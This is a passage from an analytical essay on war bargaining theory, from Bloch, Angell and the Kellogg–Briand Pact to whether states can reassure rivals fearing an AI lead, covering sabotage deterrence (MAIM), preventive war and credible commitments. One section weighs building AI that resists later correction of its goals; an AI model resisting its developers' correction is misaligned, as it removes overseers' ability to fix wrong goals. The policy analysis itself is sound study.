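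The *Convention for the Pacific Settlement of International Disputes* left similar gaps. It committed states to try mediation before fighting, but only "as far as circumstances allow". A state that accepted mediation could keep mobilising its army. The convention also set up the Permanent Court of Arbitration, which was in practice a list of arbitrators whom states could call on if both sides agreed.

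So by 1914 the great powers had an alternative to war. In its reply to Austria-Hungary's ultimatum, Serbia offered to refer the dispute to the Hague tribunal or to the great powers. Four days later the Tsar suggested the tribunal to Kaiser Wilhelm. But Austria-Hungary had already declared war, and the convention did not oblige it to accept either proposal.

### Angell's case that conquest doesn't pay

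Bloch had argued that war cost too much. The journalist Norman Angell (1909) argued in *The Great Illusion* that even the winner would gain nothing from it. In his view, modern wealth depends on credit and contracts, which cross borders. A conqueror who confiscates property destroys that credit and harms his own economy. If he leaves the property alone, its owners keep it and he gains nothing. Angell maintained that when Germany took Alsace from France in 1871, no individual German acquired any Alsatian property as spoils.

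He also cited bond prices as evidence. Belgium's 3% bonds traded at 96 and Germany's at 82, so investors apparently had more faith in a small, militarily weak country than in a large, strong one.

In the bargaining model, Bloch's argument raises the losses from war and Angell's lowers the value of the prize. If the prize in the running example is worth 20 instead of 100, war is worth 2 to A (60% of 20, minus losses of 10). If the prize is worth less than about 17, A does better by giving it up than by fighting for it.

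Angell argued that war was futile, not that it had become impossible, and he hoped to change public opinion before governments acted on the illusion that conquest was profitable. His economic claim was too strong. Peter Liberman showed in *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996) that a ruthless occupier can extract a great deal from an industrial economy, as Nazi Germany did in western Europe. A more immediate problem was that the governments of 1914 were fighting mainly over security, alliances and prestige rather than property, and a fall in the value of Alsatian factories would not have settled any of those concerns.

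### Why being right did not prevent the war

Bloch correctly predicted the trenches, the stalemate, the hunger and the collapse of empires, but he wrongly expected Russia to endure a long war better than its neighbours because it grew its own food. Russia's railways could not get enough of that food to the cities, and bread shortages in Petrograd helped bring down the Tsar in 1917. Bloch also underestimated how long governments could pay for a war by borrowing and printing money.

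Many officers ignored him. German officers tended to see him as a dilettante, and the military historian Hans Delbrück called his work amateurish. Major C. E. Webber, a British officer, took it more seriously and raised a better objection, which Farrugia quotes. He doubted that any European power would trust in the "common sense" of its neighbours. A country that disarmed because war was irrational would be safe only if all its rivals had reached the same conclusion.

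In 1914, fear of a long war seems to have changed how governments planned to fight much more than whether they fought. *Imagined War* (Morgan-Owen, 2025) rejects the "short war illusion", historians' explanation for decades that leaders chose war because they expected it to be over quickly. If that explanation were true, Bloch's argument might have deterred leaders who believed it. But German commanders thought a long war entirely possible, and they planned a rapid campaign to avoid one. They also left the Netherlands neutral so that Germany could keep importing supplies if the plan failed. In Britain, the Admiralty ordered ships that could not enter service before the middle of 1915.

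Leaders had other reasons to take the risk. The German army's standing at home depended on its claim that it could win wars, and the governments of Austria-Hungary and Russia were afraid of looking weak. Generals who were uneasy about a long war may still have failed to imagine the Somme, but the Ottoman Empire, Italy, Bulgaria and Romania all joined after the fighting had begun, and Romania did so in August 1916, after six months of slaughter at Verdun. This is strong evidence against the idea that seeing what modern weapons can do is enough to keep governments out of war.

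### Outlawing war

In August 1928 fifteen states, including Germany, Japan, Italy, France, Britain and the United States, signed the Kellogg–Briand Pact. More than sixty eventually joined. They renounced war as an instrument of national policy and promised to settle all disputes peacefully. The pact had no court, no inspectors and no penalties. Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931, Italy attacked Ethiopia in 1935, and Germany invaded Poland in 1939.

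In *The Internationalists* (2017), the Yale law professors Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro dispute the usual verdict that the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928, which outlawed war, was worthless. Before the pact, they argue, international law allowed states to keep what they conquered and expected neutral countries to treat attacker and victim alike. Once war was illegal, other states could refuse to recognise a conquest and could impose sanctions on the conqueror. In 1932 the United States announced that it would not recognise Japan's conquest of Manchuria.

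Their evidence is a count of conquests since 1816. Until 1928 there was about one every ten months, and after 1948 about one every four years. The area taken in an average year fell by about 95%, and a typical state's annual risk of losing territory to conquest fell from about 1.3% to 0.2%. They treat the two decades in between as a transition because the victors of the Second World War reversed most of the conquests from that period.

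Critics such as Stephen Walt reply that the pact poorly explains a change that came twenty years later, after a world war. By then there were also nuclear weapons, American alliances, the UN Charter and far more trade. The Soviet Union, which had joined the pact, kept much of the land it took. Dan Altman raised a different objection in a 2020 article on conquest after 1945. He found that attempts to conquer whole states had become rare, but that states still often seized small areas. They chose places with few people and no garrison, in the hope that the victim would not fight back. Altman concluded that states had become wary of starting wars but were still quite willing to take land.

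The dates make it hard to credit the pact with most of the decline. Hathaway and Shapiro are more persuasive on what happens after an invasion. Most Western governments refused for half a century to recognise the Soviet annexation of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which helped the three countries regain independence in 1991 as restored states. Non-recognition makes conquered land worth less to the conqueror, much as Angell thought economics would, but it takes effect slowly and a determined government can ignore it.

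### The plan to put the bomb under international control

The atomic bomb led to the most ambitious proposal. In June 1946 the American envoy Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic work, from uranium mining onwards, and would inspect and license the rest. No state could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for a violation. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

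Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then discuss controls. In December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not take effect without Soviet consent, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

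Both governments had reason to fear going first. If the United States destroyed its bombs before inspections began, the Soviet Union could build some in secret. If the Soviet Union let in inspectors and stopped its own programme, the United States would learn where its factories were and would still have the only bombs. Truman told Baruch that America should not throw away its gun until it was sure others could not arm against it. Stalin was already building a bomb and may never have accepted any version of the plan. Historians still argue about whether Washington expected him to. But even two sincere governments would have faced this commitment problem, and the bomb's destructive power made it worse because a rival who cheated would gain so much.

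The conferences of 1899 and 1946 failed to limit weapons for much the same reason. Governments agreed that the weapons were dangerous, but nobody could guarantee that a rival would give them up too. The 1928 pact, which required no one to disarm, attracted far more support.

### Has great-power war become less likely?

No two great powers have fought an all-out war since 1945. American and Chinese troops fought each other in Korea from 1950 to 1953, so the record starts in 1953 if China is counted as a great power at the time. The historian John Lewis Gaddis named this period the "long peace" in 1986. Critics find the label Eurocentric because so many people died in wars in Asia and Africa.

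In *Trends and Fluctuations in the Severity of Interstate Wars* (2018), the computer scientist Aaron Clauset tested statistically whether the risk of war has fallen, using data on 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. He simulated many histories in which the risk never changed. In these simulations, wars began at a constant average rate, and each war's death toll was drawn at random from the historical record, in which a few enormous wars account for most of the deaths. He then checked whether the real history looked unusual by comparison.

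The record of large wars does not show that earlier advances in weapons led states to settle disputes peacefully. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) counts ten large wars between 1914 and 1939, about one every 2.7 years, and five between 1940 and 2003, about one every 12.8 years. Declines like this occur fairly often by chance in simulations. Clauset calculated that the post-war pattern would have to last another 100 to 140 years to be a statistically significant change.

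Other methods do detect a change. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) cites studies that looked for the date when the pattern of wars shifted, and several point to about 1950 or to 1965. One also found possible dates in the 1830s, 1910 and 1994, which suggests that the result depends a good deal on the method and on which wars are included.

Clauset's result also does not show that the risk stayed the same. Large wars are so rare that even a big drop in risk would take a very long time to prove. There have been about two great-power wars a century over the past 500 years, or a 2% chance each year, and 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict* calculates that at this rate there was only a 20% chance of getting through the 80 years after 1945 without one. If the annual risk had fallen to 0.5%, the chance would have been about 67%. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally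 likely should now put about 77% on the lower one. That is a reason for some optimism, but there is still a substantial chance that the absence of a great-power war since 1945 was luck.

The psychologist Steven Pinker and the political scientist Bear Braumoeller drew opposite conclusions from much the same history. Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that almost every kind of violence has declined, and he measured war mainly by deaths relative to world population. Braumoeller replied in *Only the Dead* (2019) that this measures the average person's risk of dying in war, not how readily states fight. A war that kills a million people kills 50 in every 100,000 if the world has two billion inhabitants, but 12.5 if it has eight billion. Braumoeller instead counted how often states used force against rivals they were in a position to fight. He found no general decline until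 the end of the Cold War, when the rate fell sharply, and no sign that wars had become less likely to escalate once they began.

Braumoeller's measure fits the question of settlement better because it concerns what governments do when they have a dispute. Later events have also weakened the optimists' case. In 2011 the news digest *Apparent decline of war* reported that annual battle deaths had fallen by more than 90% since the late 1940s, but Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine eleven years later.

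### Deterrence without settlement

If the risk of great-power war did fall after 1945, 80,000 Hours lists nuclear deterrence, the spread of democracy, trade and international institutions as possible causes. Trade and democracy cannot explain why the most dangerous rivals, the United States and the Soviet Union, avoided war with each other, because they traded little and only one of them was a democracy. A Hoover Institution essay credits the destructiveness of nuclear weapons, which led both countries to limit their arsenals and avoid any strategy that might involve using them.

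Pinker doubted even this, because earlier weapons had also inspired predictions that war would end, and nuclear weapons did not stop Argentina from seizing the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982. But nuclear weapons protect remote islands poorly, and the Soviet Union could not assume that invading West Germany would be as safe as seizing the Falklands. Unlike Bloch's rifles, nuclear weapons also threaten the leaders who choose war, and could kill them within hours.

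Luck helped too. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, an American reconnaissance pilot strayed into Soviet airspace. Soviet fighters went up to intercept the plane, and American fighters carrying nuclear weapons took off to protect it. The pilot turned back in time. The crisis led the two governments to set up a hotline.

Even where nuclear deterrence has worked, it has often left the dispute unresolved. The Korean War ended with an armistice in 1953, and the two Koreas have never signed a peace treaty. India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in 1998. They fought over Kashmir the following year but kept the war small, and both still claim the territory.

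## Can a state reassure rivals who fear its future AI?

A state could probably reassure a rival that is unsure whether to fear its AI, but it would struggle to reassure one that is certain it will lose its independence. Deterrence can keep the peace for decades without a settlement, as it has in Korea, but only while both sides expect to remain able to defend themselves. A government that expects to be much weaker later may decide to fight while it still has a chance, which political scientists call a preventive war.

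Some researchers think the first state to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks, might gain a decisive strategic advantage. That means a lead so large that the state could impose its will on all its rivals and keep that position. Its rivals would then depend on its goodwill, so any that doubted it would have a reason to attack before the AI was ready.

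### Why a ruinous war can look better than waiting

Suppose A and B are disputing land and industry that are worth 100 now and will be worth 400 once AI makes them far more productive. If they fight now, B has a 40% chance of winning, and the winner keeps the land and industry for good. If B waits, A's lead in AI will cut that chance to 10%. Each side would lose 10 by fighting, whether now or later.

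Fighting now is worth 190 to B (40% of 500, minus 10). If B waits, A can give it at most the whole 100 today. Later, A will concede no more than 50 of the 400 then at stake, because A would expect 350 from a war (90% of 400, minus 10). Waiting therefore brings B at most 150, so B attacks. A would promise B a larger share of the future prize, but once A is stronger it has no reason to keep that promise.

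| Cost of war to each side | Value to B of fighting now | Most B can get by waiting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 − 10 = 190 | 100 + 40 + 10 = 150 | B attacks |
| 30 | 200 − 30 = 170 | 100 + 40 + 30 = 170 | B could go either way |
| 40 | 200 − 40 = 160 | 100 + 40 + 40 = 180 | Peace can hold |

A's growing strength takes 120 from B (30 percentage points of 400). A can make up 60 of that today by handing over the part of the current prize that B would not expect to win. The two sides' combined losses from war have to cover the other 60, or 30 each. If the later prize were worth 4,000, each side would have to lose 570. Losses from war therefore prevent this kind of war only if they are large relative to the shift in power.

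In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) use this logic to argue against a US race for superintelligence. If the first state to build it will dominate the others, China has as much reason to stop an American project as the United States has to start one. China might hold back if it did not understand the stakes, could not detect the project or thought it could win the race itself. But the case for racing assumes that governments do understand the stakes, and a project of that size would be very hard to hide. China might also gamble that a war would stay limited if it used cyberattacks or conventional missiles, and that the United States would not respond with nuclear weapons.

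Katzke and Futerman call the race a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather hold back if it knew that the other was doing so. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* starts from a prisoner's dilemma, in which cooperation produces the most economic growth but both states end up sabotaging each other. Proof of a rival's restraint would end a trust dilemma, but in a one-off prisoner's dilemma a state would sabotage its rival even with that proof.

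### Is a decisive lead likely?

There are good reasons to doubt that AI will give anyone a decisive advantage. One is Fearon's argument that nuclear deterrence would survive. Katzke and Futerman accept that a decisive advantage would require both a way around nuclear deterrence and a very sudden jump in military capability. If progress were gradual, other states could keep up or stop the leader before it gained that advantage.

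The RAND political scientist Michael Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and to reach some fields long before others. Scientists would still have to test its discoveries and factories would have to build its inventions, which could take years. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, also expect the gap between the leading powers to be too short and too uncertain to exploit.

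The strongest reply is that a state could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one by handing AI research over entirely to machines. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), who argue this in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, call it an intelligence recursion and note that most leading AI companies are planning for one. This reply weakens the argument from gradual progress more than the nuclear argument.

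Doubt about whether A will gain the lead can itself prevent war. In the example, if B's chance of winning stayed at 40%, waiting would be worth up to 270 to B (100 + 160 + 10). Since war costs each side 10, B does better by attacking only if it thinks A is more than two-thirds likely to gain the lead.

But this helps only if the rival shares the doubt. Mazarr thinks neither Washington nor Beijing currently expects a sudden, decisive moment, and reports that most accounts of Chinese official thinking describe a gradual contest in which using AI well matters as much as having the best model. That could change. In *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) describe RAND exercises on the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most tasks. Participants who expected the first state with AGI to gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive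 American response. RAND's Karl Mueller therefore advises the leading country not to oversell the military power of AGI, though companies looking for investment have a strong incentive to do so.

### Deterring a bid for dominance by threatening sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang propose that states rely on deterrence rather than trust. Each state would threaten to sabotage any rival project that looks like an attempt at AI dominance. The sabotage could start with covert operations that spoil the training of an AI model, then escalate to cyberattacks and finally to strikes on data centres. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, and believe it is already the default because states will not let a rival gain the power to destroy them.

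In the example, successful sabotage would keep B's chance of winning at 40%. B would then not need to go to war unless A started one in response.

Mazarr doubts that the threat is believable, because the United States and China each have hundreds of AI-related sites and neither could hit all of the other's without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja replied in September 2025 to an earlier version of this critique, which Mazarr wrote with two colleagues. They argue that saboteurs have easier targets, because the most advanced AI depends on huge data centres that states cannot easily put underground, on companies with lax security and on chip supply chains that a powerful state could block for months or years. They seem right that sabotage could delay a project, but a delay may not reassure a state that expects to lose everything.

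A more serious difficulty is knowing when to act. Wildeford and Oscar Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* points out that in the Cold War the trigger for action was a nuclear attack, which nobody could miss. No comparable event marks the approach of superintelligence. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that a rival's progress is harder to watch than the plan assumes. The think tank CNAS (2026) warns that the arrival of AGI may not be a distinct event or visible to outsiders.

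Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a usable line can be drawn at the point where a huge fleet of AIs designs its successors without human help. They say most projections put superintelligence months or years after that point, which leaves enough time to intervene. They also argue that vague lines can deter. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a cyberattack that blacked out a country would be obvious to everyone, while a foreign spy would have to judge how much of a company's research its AIs were doing without human help.

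Mazarr also objects that a state could probably block an attack if it reached superintelligence first, so the threat of attack might encourage it to hurry. He adds that two countries watching each other for an ill-defined danger, both ready to strike, could easily start a war by mistake. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that a state determined to race would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down. They blame the risk of mistakes on the race, and say their plan reduces that risk through gradual escalation, agreed limits and inspections.

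Bad intelligence would be dangerous under any policy, but a declared readiness to sabotage adds another danger, because a government whose data centre catches fire would have to wonder whether an attack had begun. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* compares MAIM with the standard conditions for deterrence, such as clear red lines and believable threats, and finds that the current version does not meet them.

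The two camps also disagree about whether AI projects should remain easy to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja want them visible and vulnerable, so that no state can make a secret bid for dominance. Mazarr would hide, disperse and defend them, and have the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's projects. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends making American AI more resilient. Protection makes sabotage less tempting, but it doesn't remove the fear that motivates it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if sabotage stopped working, deterrence would rest on the threat of missile attack alone, which would be dangerously unstable.

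### Defence, retaliation and reassurance

Mueller sorts the ways to discourage a preventive attack into three groups, which match denial, punishment and positive incentives in older deterrence theory. Each group changes a different part of the attacker's decision.

Denial makes an attack less likely to succeed. A state can hide, harden or defend its AI facilities, or spread the work across many places, including allied countries. These measures don't depend on anyone believing a promise, but they are often expensive and may slow the state's own progress. They may also achieve little if they leave weak points, because the attacker can choose its target.

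The threat of punishment makes an attack less attractive. American and Chinese nuclear and conventional forces probably deter a large missile attack on either country's AI industry. They are much less useful against sabotage of a training run or the murder of a researcher, since nobody would expect a nuclear response and the attacker might not be identified. Threatening to retaliate in kind may not be enough either, because a state that is losing the AI race may be willing to sacrifice its own AI projects to cripple the leader's.

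Reassurance makes peace look better to a rival. Mueller gives the example of Japan's leaders in 1941, who started a disastrous war because they thought their prospects without one were so bad. Chinese leaders who faced a decisive defeat in AI might feel the same. To reassure them, the United States could offer joint research, more openness, or trade that continues only while both sides behave well. It could even deliberately leave its AI infrastructure vulnerable, so that China could punish it for breaking a promise.

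A state that leaves its data centres exposed to reassure rivals cannot also fully protect them. Sharing technology may reduce a rival's suspicion but also improve its ability to attack. Tracing cyberattacks and most backup systems have fewer drawbacks because they threaten nobody. Mueller also cautions that China may not want to attack at all. It might prefer to let American companies pay to develop the technology first, then steal or copy the results and put them to better use.

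### What would make a promise of restraint believable?

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how reassurance might work. It considers a United States that expects to lead in AI and wants to convince its rivals that it would never use that lead to threaten their survival. Restraint would be in America's own interest if the ability to destroy its rivals is not worth the risk of war. There is a precedent in the Cold War, when the United States at several points designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for winning a nuclear war.

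Rivals can still fear a state's future AI when private companies own it. The US government already buys AI from the leading companies, and rivals may assume the two are more closely linked than they are. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military analysts treated Google DeepMind's achievements as a sign of American state power.

Any promise has to survive shifts in power and intentions. Penalties that matter to a country today may not matter once it has an overwhelming lead, and a government that is sincere now may change its mind or lose an election to someone who disagrees. Diplomatic assurances are very easy to give, so Patell and Guest look for promises backed by some kind of sacrifice.

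| Type of cost | When the state pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later, and only if it breaks its promise | Damage to its reputation after a public pledge |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Building a base abroad to protect an ally |
| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | Running that base |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers the money if it keeps its promise | A deposit that a third party holds |

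Sunk costs can help a state show that it is willing to fight, but they can't reassure a rival, because an aggressive government has more reason to bear them than a peaceful one. Suppose the United States would lose 40 in a preventive war, and dominating its rivals would be worth 400 to an aggressive American government and nothing to a restrained one. The restrained government would spend up to 40 to avoid the war. The aggressive one would spend up to 440, because avoiding the war also protects its chance to dominate. Any amount large enough to deter the aggressive government would also deter the restrained one, so the spending gives a rival no evidence that the government is restrained. Installment costs fail for the same reason.

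Tied hands can work in principle because the penalty falls only on a government that breaks its word. In the example, the penalty would have to be at least 400 to stop even an aggressive government. Damage to its reputation alone is unlikely to be that large. American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, and other countries can't do much to punish a state that no longer needs them. Reducible costs don't depend on public opinion, but the deposit would also have to be worth at least 400 when the government was deciding whether to break its word.

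Reassurance is also limited because a state's intentions can change. Patell and Guest show that a rival should hold off from war only if the chance that the restrained state will turn aggressive is at most the harm from war divided by the harm from being dominated. If war would do the rival 40 units of harm and domination 400, it can tolerate a 10% chance. A country that elects a president every four years would find that standard hard to meet.

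These calculations assume that the rival is sure the United States will gain a decisive advantage. Reassuring the rival is much easier if it has doubts. Suppose it sees a 50% chance that such an advantage is possible, a 50% chance that the United States would then get it and an 80% chance that the United States would use it to dominate. The overall risk of domination is 20%, so the rival attacks. A promise that cut the 80% to 40% would halve the overall risk to 10% and could prevent the war, although the rival would still be far from trusting the United States. The promise might also need to last only until the rival caught up. For this reason, Patell and Guest recommend combining several imperfect measures.

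### Writing respect for sovereignty into AI

The United States could also try to remove its own option to attack. Patell and Guest suggest that American model specifications, the documents that set out how developers want their AI systems to behave, could require the systems to respect other countries' sovereignty. This resembles proposals for AI that follows treaties. Such a requirement would at a minimum be a public signal. A more ambitious version would have every American system refuse to help design weapons for conquest, whoever gave the order.

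A refusal like that would restrain a government more reliably after a shift in power than a fine or a loss of reputation, because an aggressive government could not just choose to accept the penalty. But developers cannot yet make AI refuse requests reliably, and anyone with a copy of a model's internal settings can cheaply undo much of its training. A new government could therefore change the specification or remove its effects.

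Rivals would also have to believe that the known systems have these limits and that the state has no secret systems without them, which could require intrusive inspections. Even an AI that refuses to plan an invasion might develop materials or engines that make one possible, and blocking all such research would mean losing many of AI's benefits.

The restriction would then have to carry over to later generations of AI, which earlier systems will help to build. Patell and Guest consider making each system refuse to help create a successor without the same limits. That would address changes of intention directly, but developers need to be able to correct an AI that has the wrong goals, and these systems would be designed to resist such changes. Limits built into the chips might be harder to remove than those instilled through training, but the technology could take several years to develop.

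### Making a first strike harder to order

Laws could make it harder for one president to misuse an AI lead. Under the War Powers Resolution, a president who uses force without prior approval must tell Congress within 48 hours and stop within 60 days unless Congress agrees. Presidents have found ways around these limits. The Obama administration argued that air strikes on Libya in 2011 did not count as "hostilities", and the Trump administration said it did not need approval to strike Iran's nuclear programme in 2025.

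Patell and Guest suggest requiring the president to consult Congress before any first strike, meaning an attack designed to prevent or severely limit retaliation. The requirement would need to cover attacks by AI-designed weapons, which might involve no soldiers and be over in an afternoon. A 2014 bill could miss such attacks because it covered only combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or that the president expected to last, more than a week. Congress would also have to close gaps in the rules on covert action, which can let a president keep most members uninformed indefinitely.

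Such laws would do more to reassure rivals about changes in intention than about shifts in power. They would outlast the president who signed them, and a later president would have to break them openly or get Congress to repeal them. But the political penalty for breaking them might seem small compared with the gains from dominance, and if voters supported an attack, Congress might too. None of the war-powers bills that Patell and Guest discuss has become law.

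Other proposals are to appoint officials with a record of respecting sovereignty and to end the special waivers that limit what Congress learns about the most secret weapons programmes. Appointments protect only weakly against a change of intentions, because officials leave and power may change those who stay. New rules for secret AI weapons could backfire by leading rivals to expect such weapons.

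### Leaving chips abroad as a deposit

A deposit with a third party, or escrow, would give the United States something to lose if it broke a promise not to attack. Money is a poor choice for the deposit because, if the third party returned it on a fixed date, the United States could attack the day after getting it back. Patell and Guest think computer chips would work better. The United States could put many AI chips in a country over which it has little control and use them remotely for as long as it likes. If it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy them.

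The chips would stay abroad, so they would restrain later governments as well as the one that sent them. The shift in power is harder to overcome. A deposit worth 400 today might be trivial to a country that AI has made much richer, and a deposit large enough to matter then might be politically impossible now. Patell and Guest suggest a deposit that grows with the economy, or a deposit of historical treasures, which AI cannot make more plentiful.

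A country with an overwhelming military lead might also take its chips back by force. It would have to attack its rival and the host country at the same time, because the host could destroy the chips as soon as it noticed the attack on the rival. That makes aggression harder, though perhaps not by much for a country with such a large lead.

### Weapons that can only defend

In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler proposed "active shields", weapons with built-in limits that would restrict or prevent their use for attack. A missile might fire only after its sensors had detected an enemy strike. If most of the American arsenal worked this way, rivals would find an American lead in AI much less frightening, and a change of president would not immediately increase their fear.

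Rivals would have to know that nobody could remove the limits and that the United States was not secretly building ordinary weapons. A country with superior AI might quickly design replacements, so the shift in power would return. The weapons would also have to recognise an attack correctly. Their owner might fake an attack to unlock them, while an enemy might hide a real one to keep them locked. Patell and Guest point out that each side would have a reason to argue for rules it secretly knew how to fool.

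Simpler limits look more practical. Making a missile switch itself off in a rival's airspace only requires tracking its location, not determining who started the war. Nuclear weapons already have locks that stop individuals from launching them without authorisation, but these don't restrain the state that owns the weapons.

The United States could instead arrange to be punished automatically, for example by a system that cuts power to its military data centres if sensors detect an American first strike. The 2015 Iran nuclear deal is a partial precedent, because it allowed UN sanctions to return after a complaint of serious violations unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025, but Russia and China refused to recognise the result. An automatic shutdown would take effect without other states' agreement, but a false alarm could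 disarm a country that had done nothing wrong. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept such a loss of control today.

### Sharing benefits or sharing power

The leading state could also give its rivals a stake in its success. Michel Justen's *Sharing the AI Windfall* distinguishes sharing benefits, which leaves the balance of power much as it was, from sharing power, which changes it. Benefits include money, medical technology, defences against biological weapons and monitored access to AI models. Sharing power could mean handing over the models themselves, advanced military technology or a veto over how the leader develops and uses its most powerful systems. The two overlap, because a large enough gift of money also makes a country more powerful.

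The Marshall Plan, through which the United States helped rebuild western Europe after the Second World War, shows that giving benefits to other countries can also serve the giver's interests. But most of the recipients were becoming American allies. A rival that fears for its survival has to consider that the benefits could stop. The United States could cut off online access to an AI model at any time, and a promise of future income would be worth little once the United States no longer needed to keep it.

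In the original example, with war costing each side 10, B was 40 short of having a reason to wait. An extra 40 today that A could never take back would close the gap, but a promise of 40 later would not. Sharing power instead limits how far B's position will decline. If B's later chance of winning fell to 20% rather than 10%, waiting would be worth up to 190 (100 + 80 + 10), the same as fighting. At 30%, it would be worth up to 230, and B would have good reason to keep the peace.

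Sharing power therefore deals with the fear more directly, but it is riskier for the state that shares it. The rival could use a powerful shared model to build weapons, and other groups might steal the model. American help with civilian nuclear energy under the Atoms for Peace programme may have contributed to the spread of nuclear weapons. Justen adds that rewards for slowing down could encourage states to speed up their AI programmes first, so that they have more to bargain with.

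A veto avoids giving away the technology, but it lasts only as long as the leader respects it. Justen acknowledges that treaties, inspections and deposits may all stop working once a state can break its promises with almost no penalty. Small, reversible steps could help before then. China might pause its most advanced AI work but keep its laboratories, so it could restart if the United States broke the agreement. This would protect China only while the American lead was small enough to close.

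## Can AI help rivals reveal secrets and keep promises?

AI might help rivals share military secrets safely and make promises that others can believe. But the most ambitious proposals require governments to prove to a rival what their software will do, and no government can do that yet. Using AI to improve forecasts is simpler, but each side would still have good reason to mislead the other.

### Would a better forecast settle the argument?

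Suppose A thinks it has an 80% chance of winning a war over a prize worth 100, B puts A's chance at 50%, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. A holds out for at least 70, and B will concede no more than 60. If both trusted a forecast that put A's chance at 65%, both would prefer any split that gave A between 55 and 75 to fighting. The forecast wouldn't have to be very precise. A deal is possible whenever the two sides' estimates differ by less than 20 percentage points, because they would lose a combined 20 by fighting.

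Each side has a reason to distort the forecast, because every percentage point moves the bargaining range by one point. If B could bring the forecast down from 65% to 50%, the range would fall to 40–60. To do that, B might exaggerate its missile stocks or hide its shortage of trained crews. *AI Prediction Services and Risks of War*, a blog post from a summer research project at Stanford, doubts for this reason that better prediction would leave states with fewer secrets. It cites a model by Adam Meirowitz and Anne Sartori in which states that start with no secrets create some, for example by arming unpredictably.

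Rivals might also refuse to trust the same forecast. Each could run its own national system and trust only its own results, much as politicians argued over competing models during the pandemic. And a perfect forecast would not restrain a ruler who benefits from war even if the country loses. One reader of the post gave the example of a dictator who starts a war to silence opponents at home.

### What spy satellites did

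The most direct evidence that openness reduces fighting comes from research on reconnaissance satellites. *Spying from Space* (Early and Gartzke, 2021) examined pairs of states from 1950 to 2010 and counted military disputes with many casualties. Such disputes were significantly less likely if either the potential attacker or its target had reconnaissance satellites, and the effect was strongest when both did. In a Lowy Institute article, the two political scientists add that the result for targets held after they allowed for differences in power, distance, alliances and existing rivalries.

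Their explanation is that spying by satellite is unusual. A human spy or a hacked computer is useful only while the victim doesn't know about it, so a state that learns a secret this way is tempted to use it in an attack before the victim fixes the problem. Everyone knows about satellites, and hiding an army from them is hard. An attacker that knows its target is watching can't count on surprise, which Japan relied on at Pearl Harbor. Both sides can also consider what the satellites show when they negotiate.

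The statistics can't fully separate the effect of satellites from other causes of peace. The first three countries to launch spy satellites, the United States, the Soviet Union and China, also had nuclear weapons. Satellites also show forces better than intentions. Newspapers around the world published images of Russian troops gathering near Ukraine before the 2022 invasion, and Russia attacked anyway. Gartzke and Early later wrote that satellites were showing Ukrainian soldiers where Russia was preparing to strike. That information helps a defender, but it comes too late to prevent the war.

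AI is also much harder to see from above than an army. In her volume with colleagues, the political scientist Sarah Kreps points out that AI progress lies in data, private code and computer clusters, so a rival has nothing like a missile to count.

### Is uncertainty the main danger?

Kreps argues that the period before AGI arrives is the most dangerous, because nobody knows how far rivals have got or what they would fight over. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union stumbled through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She therefore prefers fast, visible progress to slow, secret progress. Governments could publish test results and how much computing power they use without revealing their designs.

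She also hopes AGI would make crises easier to understand. It could estimate how sanctions would hurt the country imposing them, or whether a blockade would draw in other states. Governments and companies would keep their own systems but agree on common ways to test them and report results. Even partial agreement about the likely consequences of a move might stop one side from misreading the other.

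Kreps accepts that a state that opens up alone may lose out to one that stays secretive. Miles Brundage objects in the same volume that speed is dangerous because companies in a race cut corners on safety. A government that is racing has more to hide, so the speed Kreps wants could work against the openness she also wants. Learning more about a rival can also make war look unavoidable, as Powell's example of Britain and Hitler showed.

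More information can even harm the side that receives it. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a defender is equally likely to be strong or weak. The table shows what each side gets from each of the attacker's choices.

| Attacker's choice | If the defender is strong | If the defender is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Attack in force | Defender 0, attacker −2 | Defender −10, attacker 3 |
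| Make a minor attack | Defender 2, attacker 1 | Defender 2, attacker 2 |
| Stay away | Defender 3, attacker 2 | Defender 3, attacker 0 |

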